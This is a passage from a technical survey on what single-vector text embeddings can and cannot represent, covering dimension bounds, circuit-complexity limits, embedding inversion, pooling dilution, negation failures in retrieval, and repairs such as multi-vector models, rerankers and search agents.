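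*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches by hand and attributed 40.2 per cent of them to embeddings with too few dimensions. In tests with shortened embeddings, easy queries needed only 32 dimensions and the hardest needed 256, and performance levelled off beyond the required size. The full embeddings already had 384 dimensions, so it is doubtful that adding more would have fixed so many of the failures. To show that dimension caused a particular failure, one would have to prove that no other set of vectors of the same size could have avoided it, which manual inspection can't do.

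So the evidence suggests that models fail on LIMIT because they generalize poorly, rather than because their vectors have too few dimensions. Dimension is a more plausible cause of failure when queries have hundreds of relevant documents, or when a system must keep a comfortable margin after compressing its vectors.

### The same limits in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "aspirin, treats, headache". Link prediction fills in missing facts by ranking all entities in the graph as answers to a query such as "aspirin, treats, ?". Many link prediction models score each answer by the dot product of two vectors, so the same mathematics applies to the matrix of scores, which has one row per query and one column per entity.

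*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) proves that an embedding-based model needs at least N − 1 dimensions to rank N entities in every possible order, however powerful the network that produces the query vector. With three entities and one dimension, for example, the sign of the query determines which way the ranking runs, so the model can produce only two of the six orders.

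A particular graph requires far fewer dimensions. Ranking all correct answers above all wrong ones takes at least r − 1 dimensions, where r is the sign rank of the graph's matrix. If all correct answers must also get the same score, as a model needs for accurate probabilities, the minimum is the matrix's ordinary rank minus one, which is usually much larger.

No practical method can calculate the sign rank of a large graph, but the polynomial construction gives a dimension that is always enough. If no query has more than c correct answers, 2c + 1 dimensions suffice. The number is smaller if correct answers stand next to each other in the list of entities, because the polynomial then has to cross zero only twice for each block of neighbouring answers. Badreddine and colleagues reordered the entities in four graphs to take advantage of this:

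| Graph | Entities | Most correct answers to one query | Sufficient dimension | After reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 4,364 | 8,729 | 1,185 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 15,036 | 30,073 | 7,105 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 29,328 | 58,657 | 6,051 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 18,420 | 36,841 | 8,471 |

Their experiments mostly used 200 or 1,000 dimensions. Every number of dimensions the table lists as sufficient is higher, but that doesn't prove the models had too few, because the true minimum could be much lower.

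To test whether the limit matters in practice, Badreddine and colleagues replaced the usual output layer with a mixture of four softmaxes. The mixture combines four sets of probabilities, so the result no longer has low rank. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At 1,000 dimensions, the new layer raised this score by 0.021 to 0.035 on the three larger graphs and by only 0.002 on the smallest, as the theory would suggest.

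Two details weaken this explanation. The new layer also contains additional network layers, which help even without the mixture. On ogbl-biokg, the DistMult model improved from 0.801 to 0.821 with these layers and a single softmax, and to 0.837 with four softmaxes, so more than half of the gain didn't come from removing the rank limit. The mixture also helped less at 200 dimensions than at 1,000, and at 200 it brought no average gain on ogbl-biokg. If rank were the main constraint, the gains should be largest for the shortest vectors.

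## Which properties of a text can its embedding fail to carry?

An embedding can lack a property of its text even if it has plenty of dimensions. A simple downstream head can use the property only if the encoder (the transformer that produces the embedding) has already computed it, and the limits on fixed-depth transformers apply to that computation.

### From circuits to embeddings

If an encoder has a fixed number of layers, a fixed width and O(log n) bits per number, the TC0 bound implies that a constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can compute every bit of its embedding. Such a circuit can also compute a linear head's weighted sum and compare it with a threshold, or run a small feed-forward network. Connecting the encoder's circuit to the head's still gives constant depth, so the encoder and head together compute only functions in TC0. If a property lies outside TC0, every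 such pair gives a wrong answer for some text.

Suppose a text narrates the shell game with five cups, one shuffle per sentence, and the question is whether every cup ends up where it started. A very simple circuit can turn a list of shuffles into such sentences, so answering the question from the story is at least as hard as answering it from the list. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no linear head can answer it from the embeddings of a fixed-depth encoder at every length. A search system that takes the dot product of the story's embedding with that of the query "every cup is back in place" has the same limit, because a dot product is also a weighted sum. No fixed cut-off in the score can separate the matching stories from the others at every length. The argument doesn't apply to stories with few shuffles, since 24 layers are enough for at least 16.

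A more powerful head doesn't help here. With fixed width and logarithmic precision, the whole embedding has only O(log n) bits, so it has polynomially many possible values. A polynomial-size table can therefore list the head's answer for each value, and a constant-depth circuit can look it up. The argument applies to any head, no matter how much computation it uses, but it requires the slightly stronger assumption that TC0 circuits can't solve the cup problem even if each input length has its own specially built circuit. With n bits per number, the table would be too large, and the argument would hold only for heads that are themselves in TC0.

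### A different vector for every text

If an embedding identifies its text uniquely, it determines every property of that text, so one might object that it cannot fail to carry any of them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, no two different inputs to a language model have the same last-token vector. Their theorem covers models with a causal mask, smooth activation functions, a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, trained from random initial weights for any finite number of gradient steps.

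The proof considers the squared distance between the vectors of two different texts, as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two texts different vectors. For example, one attention head can put almost all its attention on the first token where the texts differ. Random weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two texts the same vector. The same is true for all pairs together, because there are finitely many pairs of texts up to the maximum length. It also remains true after a gradient step, because a step can't map a region with volume onto a set with no volume, except in special cases that have probability zero.

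Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six language models. They compared 100,000 texts, or about five billion pairs, and found none. For two models, they also took the ten texts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again no two vectors were the same.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so at least two different strings of about 3,900 tokens must share a vector. Ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens, so longer texts may still have distinct vectors. Rounding can also give much shorter texts the same vector if they are repetitive, as in the representational collapse that Barbero and colleagues measured. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric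 Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) rounded the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The hidden states of the texts that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together as the texts got longer.

The circuit argument withstands the objection even without rounding. A list of shuffles determines where the cups end up, but someone still has to follow the shuffles to find out. If an embedding identifies the list, a program could recover it and follow the cups one by one, but the program would then be doing the tracking that the encoder didn't do.

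### Getting the text back

Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the exact text, but it needs the hidden state at every position. It finds the first token by trying candidates until one produces the observed state, then does the same for the second, and so on. It made no errors on 100 texts of 20 tokens each. Nikolaou and colleagues do not show how to recover the text efficiently from the last position's state alone, which is all an embedding provides.

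Trained models can often recover a text approximately from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which uses one network to guess the text and another to correct the guess. After each correction, the system embeds the new guess and compares the result with the original embedding. It recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and got 94 per cent. For texts of about 81 tokens the rate was 8 per cent, though most individual words were still right. The longer texts were embedded with a different model, so length may not explain the whole drop.

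Newer commercial embeddings also reveal a lot. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. Vec2Text recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring differences in capitals and in spaces at the ends. The health-related instructions often use set phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which probably makes them easier to guess.

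If a system recovers a text exactly, the embedding must have distinguished it from the same text without a "not", with another number, or with subject and object swapped. These experiments didn't score negation or subject and object roles separately, but exact recovery requires getting both right. Guessing from context can help with ordinary sentences more than with passwords. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4 per cent of hard ones from OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings. So embeddings can carry arbitrary letters and digits, at least in short texts.

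Vectors from models not trained to produce embeddings give a less precise picture. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate a language model's last-token vector into input for a second language model, which then tried to reconstruct the text. The table gives the results for 16-token passages from Wikipedia, on scales from 0 to 1. The first two columns measure overlap in single words and in pairs of adjacent words. GPT-4.1-mini scored the other three.

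| Source of the vector | Words | Word pairs | Sentence structure | Names and other entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Text reconstructed from an embedding preserves the topic better than the wording, and its numbers are often wrong. In one example, a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards was reconstructed as one about 14 films submitted to the 80th. For Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap with the original fell from 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. These scores measure how much this method recovered, which may be less than the vector contains.

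### Three causes of one wrong answer

When a head fails to read a property from an embedding, there are three possible causes:

| Cause | Example | Can a stronger head succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder never computed the property | the vector identifies a long list of shuffles, but not in a form that shows where the cups end up | only if it does the missing steps itself |
| Pooling or rounding removed the property | two texts with different answers have the same vector | no |
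| The property is there, but a simple head can't read it | the answer depends on a combination of numbers in the vector | yes |

To make the last case exact, we need a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's definition, the message contains full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

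Let X be the embedding, Y the property and V the set of heads we allow. Each head f in V outputs probabilities for the possible values of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any allowed head can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for heads that ignore the embedding. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

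I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

A double negative shows the difference that the choice of heads makes. In "it isn't true that the shop isn't open", the two negations cancel out. Suppose an embedding contains a number a, which is −1 if the main clause is negated and +1 if it isn't, and a number b that does the same for the other clause. The shop is open if a = b. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear head can only give both answers a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. But a network with two hidden units can compute

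ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

which is 2 if a = b and 0 otherwise. For heads of this kind, the usable information is a full bit.

Computation can't increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information, as decoding a message does. An encoder's layers are useful for the same reason. If V contains all TC0 heads and the cup problem lies outside TC0, the usable information about the cups must be less than the full amount at some text lengths. The circuit argument alone doesn't show how much less, because it proves only that some texts get the wrong answer.

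The amount of usable information can also depend on how long the reader searches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adjusts candidate inputs until they reproduce the observed states. On web text, exact recovery rose from 66.9 to 97.5 per cent when the search had twice as many steps and five times as many candidates, so most of the earlier failures were due to the smaller search.

Rounding an embedding can make this kind of search fail without harming other uses. Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits and measured the overlap between original and recovered texts on a scale of 0 to 100. On ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, the overlap fell from 59 to 19, while retrieval quality stayed the same. Retrieval evidently depends on coarser differences between texts than their exact wording. Since they hadn't trained Vec2Text on rounded vectors, some of the lost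 wording may still be recoverable.

### Masks and averages

Under a causal mask, the vector for "bank" in "the bank was steep" can't depend on "steep", which comes later. A mean embedding includes such vectors, even though they don't reflect the words that follow them. A last-token embedding avoids this problem, but a single position then has to hold all the information the embedding carries about the text.

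*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) fed a text to Mistral 7B twice in a row, so that even the first word of the second copy could receive information from the whole text. The experiment compared sentences with the same opening and different endings, using only the vectors of the opening. These vectors were identical with a single copy, but in the second copy they differed according to the ending. Switching off the causal mask, which blocks information from later words, works badly instead because the weights were trained with it. In *Token Prepending* (2024), switching it off for the input sentence lowered a model's average score on sentence similarity from 76.9 to 43.7.

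Averaging can also lose word order. If we average fixed word vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same embedding, so no prediction head can determine from it who bit whom. A transformer can avoid this by computing the roles before it averages. For example, an attention head can mark "dog" as the word before "bit". The average still contains that mark, but with a weight of only 1/n in a text of n tokens, so it weakens as the text grows.

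The same dilution affects whole sentences. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat a text's embedding as the average of k sentence vectors of length one, rescaled to length one. If C is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between two of the sentences, they prove that the average cosine between a sentence and the whole text is

√(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

If a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' unit-length embeddings, ten sentences with a cosine of 0.7 to each other will each have a cosine of 0.85 with the text. For ten unrelated sentences with a cosine of 0 to each other, that figure is only 0.32, so a query that matches one of them perfectly would score about 0.32 against the text.

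Real encoders process the whole text together, so the formula is an approximation. Gao and colleagues tested its prediction on groups of ten sentences from scientific papers. They embedded the sentences in each group separately and then as one text. As predicted, groups with more varied sentences were further from their joint embedding, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

### When vectors become too similar

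Averaging also makes different texts look alike. Suppose two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.1, and each text consists of ten random sentences. The parts that differ largely cancel out in the average, while the shared part remains. After rescaling, two such texts have a cosine of about

0.1 × 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.53

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. Between the shortest and longest versions, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to measure similarity, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with the sentence encoder BGE. With mpnet, another sentence encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. So whether similarity rises with length depends on the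 model, and a transformer can largely avoid the effect at these lengths.

The effect of text length on embeddings, where it occurs, can lead to false conclusions. In an earlier study, Liu had found that only conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in opinion or topic. On average, 81 per cent of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

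Gao and colleagues argue that changes of topic within a text, rather than its length, cause most of the crowding. The Reddit experiment can't separate the two, since a longer excerpt may also cover more topics. But length also has some effect of its own. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that repeating a document changes its embedding, although the repetition adds no new topic and would leave a plain average unchanged.

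Two texts' embeddings can have a high cosine similarity and still preserve differences between the texts. Gao and colleagues found an average cosine distance between sentences of about 0.2 for one popular encoder and 0.8 for another, yet describe the two as broadly comparable in practical tasks. If all vectors share a large common component, subtracting it can make the remaining differences easier to compare, provided rounding hasn't already removed them.

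The vectors within a text can also become alike. Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas proved in 2021 that in a network made only of attention, the vectors at all positions approach one another extremely fast with depth. They called this rank collapse. For example, if the new vector at each of two positions is 0.75 times its old vector plus 0.25 times the other's, the difference between the two halves in every layer. After twelve layers, it is 1/4,096 of what it was.

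Each layer of an actual transformer also adds its input back to its output (a residual connection), normalizes and applies a feed-forward network. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) confirms that attention alone leads to collapse under every mask it tested, but finds that normalization and residual connections counteract it in pretrained models. Collapse can still occur before training. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) cites work that found nearly identical vectors after only 12 layers at random initial weights, and shows that dropout or smaller initial weights prevent this. Rank collapse is therefore mainly a problem at the start of training deep networks, and doesn't imply that a trained encoder must lose the differences between words.

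### What a probe can establish

Researchers often test for a property with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states or embeddings. The probe's accuracy on new texts gives an estimate of usable information for one set of heads and one kind of text. Li, Guo and Andreas, for example, used a linear probe to recover the parity of the swaps.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property, because the information may have no effect on later layers. Testing for use requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes, as Li, Guo and Andreas did when they copied states from one run to another. A large probe may also compute the property itself. A powerful network given enough of the text can work out who did what to whom even if the encoder never did.

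Another risk is that a probe relies on a shortcut, such as text length. In DeBERTa's embeddings of Reddit comments, Liu and Shu found a correlation of 0.52 between the log of a comment's length and its embedding's cosine similarity with the average direction. If negated sentences in a test set are longer than the others, a probe could appear to detect negation by measuring length. Pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", rule out this shortcut because both sentences have the same length.

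Probes also need a control for what they can learn without the embedding. When Zhao and colleagues trained their decoder on vectors paired with unrelated texts, its performance collapsed, so its normal results depended on the vectors.

When a probe fails, the embedding may still contain the property in a form the probe can't read, as with the double negative and a linear head. Nikolaou and colleagues go further and argue that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". Their theorem implies this for last-token vectors in exact arithmetic, but not for embeddings that have been averaged or rounded to a few bits. Even for those last-token vectors, the property may still have to be computed from the embedding, just as the final arrangement of the cups has to be worked out from a list of shuffles.

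## How reliable are tasks built on embeddings, and which repairs help?

Most users of embeddings want to find texts about the right subject, and few need to track a sequence of changes, such as cups being shuffled. Embeddings are good at finding texts by subject. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) searched 90,406 documents with four current embedding models. Each model put the right document among the first five results for about 94 per cent of 3,452 queries.

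Embeddings are well suited to representing a text's topic because many of its words usually reflect it. Changing one word rarely changes the topic, so topic is a low-sensitivity function, the kind that training favours, and it tends to survive averaging and rounding. Searching a very large collection doesn't require very large vectors either. Bangachev and colleagues point to DPR, a search model with 768-dimensional vectors that performs very well on about 20 million passages.

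### Queries that say what to leave out

Every query in that experiment also named a subject to exclude, as in "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport". The document about the excluded subject was among the first five results for 73 to 89 per cent of queries, depending on the model.

To repair this, Kim and colleagues have a language model write the unwanted part as a second query. If d is a document's vector, q the vector of the full query and t the vector of the unwanted part, the new score is, apart from a rescaling,

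d · q − β (d · t)

Setting β to 0.3 cut the share of queries with the excluded document in the first five results from 74 to 43 per cent with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and from 89 to 54 per cent with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The share with the right document in the first five fell by less than one percentage point. Setting β to 1 removed nearly all the excluded documents but also many right answers, partly because a good answer can mention the excluded subject in passing.

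The new score equals d · (q − βt), so this is still an ordinary search, with a different query vector. The document vectors and the single dot product therefore already allowed much better results, but the encoder had failed to turn "without" into a subtraction.

Negation inside the documents is harder. The NevIR benchmark uses pairs of passages that differ only in a negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair comes with two queries, one for each passage, and a system must rank the passages correctly for both queries. Guessing succeeds for 25 per cent of pairs.

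Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested a search that combined embeddings with two kinds of keyword matching. It ranked the right passage higher for 52.3 per cent of single queries, but got both queries right in only 10.8 per cent of 1,363 pairs. It therefore got exactly one query right in about 83 per cent of pairs, as happens when a system prefers the same passage whatever the question. Processing a single negation in a short passage takes only a few steps, so the theorems on depth don't explain this failure.

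Misleading documents also affect keyword search. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to six collections and measured how well the first 20 results still covered the requested facts. On one collection, the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by 0.13 for BM25, a keyword method, 0.27 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 0.25 for a Jina model. BM25 had the smallest drop on all six collections by this measure, but not always by a second one.

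### Questions that need reasoning

*BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues, collects 1,385 real queries that require reasoning to match with the right documents. For example, the right document for a mathematics problem may state a theorem that helps solve it. The usual measure, nDCG@10, scores the first ten results from 0 to 100 and gives a relevant document less weight the lower it appears.

The scores in the table come from several 2026 studies. Liu, Liang and colleagues trained an existing embedding model further (*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*). Luo, Zhao and colleagues built AURA, which writes some reasoning before it embeds the query (*Learning When to Think*). Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues let a language model search repeatedly (*Beyond Semantic Similarity*). They also list INF-X-Retriever, the leading system in March 2026.

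| System | What happens at search time | BRIGHT score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | keyword search | 14.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | one vector per text | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | one vector per text | 18.7 |
| The same model after further training | one vector per text | 30.5 |
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | one vector per text | 33.8 |
| AURA-4B | writes about 96 tokens, then embeds | 34.7 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | repeated searches | 50.8 |
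| INF-X-Retriever | rewrites the query, then one vector search | 63.4 |

Further training on 4,963 queries raised Qwen3-Embedding-4B's score by almost 12 points without changing its depth or vector length, so that part of the gap came from training. The training method mattered little, since the model scored 30.1 when trained on the same queries with the standard InfoNCE loss.

The highest score also comes from a search with single vectors. According to its developers' page, *INF X Retriever*, the system reduces a long query to its intent and then runs one embedding search. A single dot product can therefore give much better results on BRIGHT if something first interprets the query. However, the system is partly specialized. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than plain search with the same embedding model on ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of business documents (62.3 against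 64.4).

By July 2026, search agents using the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 53 on four of BRIGHT's twelve subjects, according to *A New Role for Relevance* (2026). This score isn't directly comparable with the table because it leaves out the other eight subjects.

BRIGHT lists few relevant passages per query, often from only one or two web pages. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, BRIGHT-Pro. Experts divided each of its 739 queries into the points that a good answer must cover, nearly four on average, and found passages for each point. The score rewards results that cover different points. BGE-Reasoner-8B scored 68.0, Qwen3-Embedding-8B 49.5, text-embedding-3-large 45.8 and BM25 40.3. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on complementary passages scored 55.3, higher than general-purpose models twice its size.

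### Long documents

A short relevant passage in a long document can have too little influence on the document's vector. Popular benchmarks rarely test this. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) reports that the median passage in MS MARCO, the most common search benchmark, is 50 words long. Truncation can cause the same problem. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that an embedding model discards any text beyond its input limit without warning. If the limit is 512 tokens, the vector reflects only the first few hundred words.

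Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, separated the two problems by using models that can read long inputs. They hid a relevant sentence in documents of different lengths and recorded how often the right document ranked first. At 4,000 tokens, embedding the whole document worked as well as embedding it in pieces. At 32,000 tokens, embedding the whole document succeeded in only 8 per cent of cases, while embedding chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens separately and averaging their vectors succeeded in more than 64 per cent.

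The averaged vector has no more dimensions than the original, so dimension can't explain the difference. If the 32 chunks are unrelated, each has a cosine of only about 0.18 with the average, but that can be enough because competing documents contain no matching chunk. The method needs no training or extra storage. It raised the best model's average score across eight measures from 63.4 to 81.9. Chunks of 128 tokens lowered the score to 61.2, probably because they contain too little context.

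### Classification, similarity and hidden states

A classifier with a few labels doesn't have to retrieve every combination of documents, so the limits that embedding dimension places on search hardly matter. Sorting news by subject or messages by language is a good use of embeddings. A label that depends on one clause, such as whether a patient consented, is riskier because the encoder may dilute or ignore that clause. If the label depends on a long series of updates, the limits of a fixed-depth encoder can also apply.

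Similarity has a geometric limit of its own, because a single number has to cover every way in which texts can be alike. Suppose one medical paper has a cosine of 0.9 with a second paper on the same disease, and also 0.9 with a third that uses the same method. The angle between the second and third papers can't exceed the sum of the other two angles, so their cosine must be at least

2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62

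even if those two papers have nothing in common. Separate vectors for disease and method avoid this. *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026) tests a related repair, in which a language model picks out the sentences about one aspect and the system embeds only those. The best models in the test, which date from 2024, picked the right sentences only about 40 per cent of the time, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100 sentences.

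Embeddings can find candidate duplicates, including reworded copies, but they are unsafe to rely on for the final decision because two contracts that differ by one "not" can have almost the same vector. A fixed similarity cut-off can also produce more false matches among long texts, since the average cosine similarity between unrelated texts rises with length in some models. Comparing the texts directly identifies exact copies, and a reranker can check the remaining candidates.

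Reading a property from hidden states avoids some of these problems. A probe with access to every position doesn't depend on pooling and can use a middle layer if the property is clearest there. The fixed number of layers still limits what the states contain. With a causal mask, the probe also has to read a position after the relevant words.

### What each repair adds

**Several vectors per text.** Multi-vector models keep one vector for each token. To score a document, they find the best match in it for each query token and add up the results:

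score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Multi-vector models, which use a vector for each token, avoid the limits of a single dot product, so Weller and colleagues recommend them. One also did much better on LIMIT than any single-vector model. But multi-vector models need more storage and computation. In the tests of *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026), queries have up to 256 tokens and documents up to 2,048, so comparing one pair can take 524,288 dot products instead of one. If each token vector has 128 numbers, the longest documents take 64 times as much space as a single vector with 4,096. The depth limit remains, because each token vector comes from the same fixed stack of layers and a constant-depth circuit can compute the maxima and the sum that give the score.

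**Rerankers.** A cross-encoder reads the query and a document as one text instead of first compressing each into a vector, so attention can compare their tokens directly in every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this takes a full pass through the network for every query-document pair, so systems use it only on a short list from a faster search.

Bian and colleagues reranked the first 20 results on the NevIR pairs. A BGE cross-encoder raised the share of pairs with both queries right from 10.8 to 43.4 per cent, and the language model Qwen3-14B raised it to 59.0 per cent. The cross-encoder has a fixed depth, but Qwen wrote out reasoning before grading each passage, using up to 6,144 tokens per passage, or about 123,000 per query. Because Qwen is also a much larger model, the comparison doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

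A weak reranker can make results worse. On the BRIGHT benchmark, Su and colleagues report a score of 14.5 for BM25. Reranking its first 100 results with the small model MiniLM lowered the score to 8.3, while reranking them with GPT-4 raised it to 17.0. Even a perfect reranker can't recover a document that the first search missed.

**Keyword search.** BM25 in effect gives every word its own dimension instead of fitting all words into a few thousand numbers, so it can match a rare name or product code exactly. Hybrid systems add BM25's score to an embedding search's score, which requires a second index but no additional neural network. Exact matching can't help when two passages share nearly all their words, as the hybrid system's score of 10.8 per cent on negation shows.

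Keyword search becomes more useful when a language model chooses the search terms. After three rounds of searching in the BRIGHT-Pro experiments by Zhao and colleagues, an agent using BM25 keyword search covered the required points almost as well as one using Qwen3-Embedding-8B (51.5 against 51.8).

Giving a model the text twice lets tokens in the second copy draw on the whole text, despite the causal mask. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* reports a gain of over 9 per cent on a broad benchmark without further training, but only about 0.7 per cent after fine-tuning, so training can teach a model to compensate for most of the mask's effect. Doubling the tokens doubles most of the computation and roughly quadruples the comparisons between positions. The size of the stored vector and the number of layers stay the same.

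**Writing before embedding** is the only one of these repairs that adds sequential steps to the embedding itself, because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. AURA writes an average of 96 tokens per query and embeds the query together with this text. After each sentence, a small network estimates whether the vector is still improving. Stopping early cut the time per query from 4.6 to 0.76 seconds. Longer reasoning can also make the vector worse, since more than half of the queries were past their best point by the tenth step.

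Comparisons with the same embedding model suggest that the extra steps aren't the main source of the gain. When Liu and colleagues used queries with reasoning written by GPT-4, Qwen3-Embedding-4B's score on BRIGHT rose from 18.7 to 22.0. After they trained the model on reasoning queries, the same written reasoning added only 0.6 points. The trained model had evidently learned to provide in one pass much of what GPT-4 had added. The quality of the writing matters too. In tests by Luo and colleagues, queries rewritten by a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the scores of all four search methods.

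Generating text before embedding the query also adds no computation steps to the documents' vectors. If the relevant fact is where the cups end up in a story, the system would have to generate text before embedding each story. At 96 tokens per document, a million documents would take 96 million tokens, but the system would only have to do this once.

An agent can improve retrieval by splitting a question into parts, reading the results and searching again. A single search scored 38.3 on BRIGHT. With the same embedding model, the agent built by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues scored 41.3 using the open model gpt-oss-120b and 50.8 using Claude Opus 4.5. On business documents, a query took 107 seconds on average instead of 0.67 and used about 764,000 input tokens. That much time and computation is reasonable for a research question but not for a search box.

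### How to test an embedding

A useful test changes one source of difficulty at a time. Suppose the task is to track who has which office after a series of swaps. Each test item can have two versions that contain the same sentences in a different order and end with different office assignments, so that topic, vocabulary and length don't reveal the answer. The number of swaps can range from 2 to 64, and unrelated sentences can pad the text to 500, 2,000 or 8,000 words.

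If accuracy falls as unrelated text increases while the number of swaps stays the same, dilution is the likely cause. If it falls as swaps increase while the length stays the same, the encoder isn't carrying out enough steps, because it has too few layers or hasn't learned to use them. The same kind of test works for negation, with phrases such as "it isn't true that" nested one to eight deep and neutral words added to keep the length constant.

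For search, Lyu and colleagues offer a direct measure of dilution. Let s be the similarity between the query and the whole document, m the similarity of the best chunk, and a the average over all chunks. Their index, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

(m − s) / (m − a)

The index is 0 if the whole document matches as well as its best chunk, and 1 if it matches no better than an average chunk. If the best chunk scores m = 0.8, the average chunk a = 0.3 and the whole document s = 0.4, the index is 0.8, which means that embedding the whole document loses 80% of the best chunk's advantage over an average chunk. The index is unreliable when m and a are nearly equal, so Lyu and colleagues leave out such cases.

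The next step is to train heads of different strength, such as a linear head and a small network, on the same embeddings and compare their accuracy only on new texts. Accuracy on the training texts can mislead because a linear head with 1,024 inputs can fit any yes-or-no labels on 1,025 texts, even random ones, unless the texts' vectors all lie on one hyperplane.

Finally, a full language model should answer the same questions from the text itself, once immediately and once after writing out its steps. Ideally it is the model from which the developers made the embedding model. The pattern of failures suggests where the problem lies:

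| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A linear head fails, a small network succeeds | the property is in the vector, but a linear head can't read it | a stronger head |
| Both heads fail, the full model answers immediately | pooling or the embedding training lost the property | fine-tuning or a reranker |
| The full model succeeds only after writing | one pass doesn't do enough steps | writing before embedding |
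| The full model fails even after writing | missing knowledge or skill, or an unclear question | a better model, or an ordinary program |

The third result doesn't prove that the architecture has too few layers, because training may not have taught the model to use the layers it has. Fine-tuning on examples of the same length can help distinguish these explanations. The full model also has to read texts as long as those used to make the embeddings. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B became much worse at solving problems by the time their input reached 7,000 tokens, although they could still find the relevant text almost as well as before.

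A search test should include the whole collection, not just pairs of similar texts. When Bian and colleagues trained a ranking model only on the NevIR pairs, it ranked the right passage above the other one more often than the hybrid search did (56.6 against 52.3 per cent of queries). But the right passage's average position in the full list fell from 4th to 92nd.
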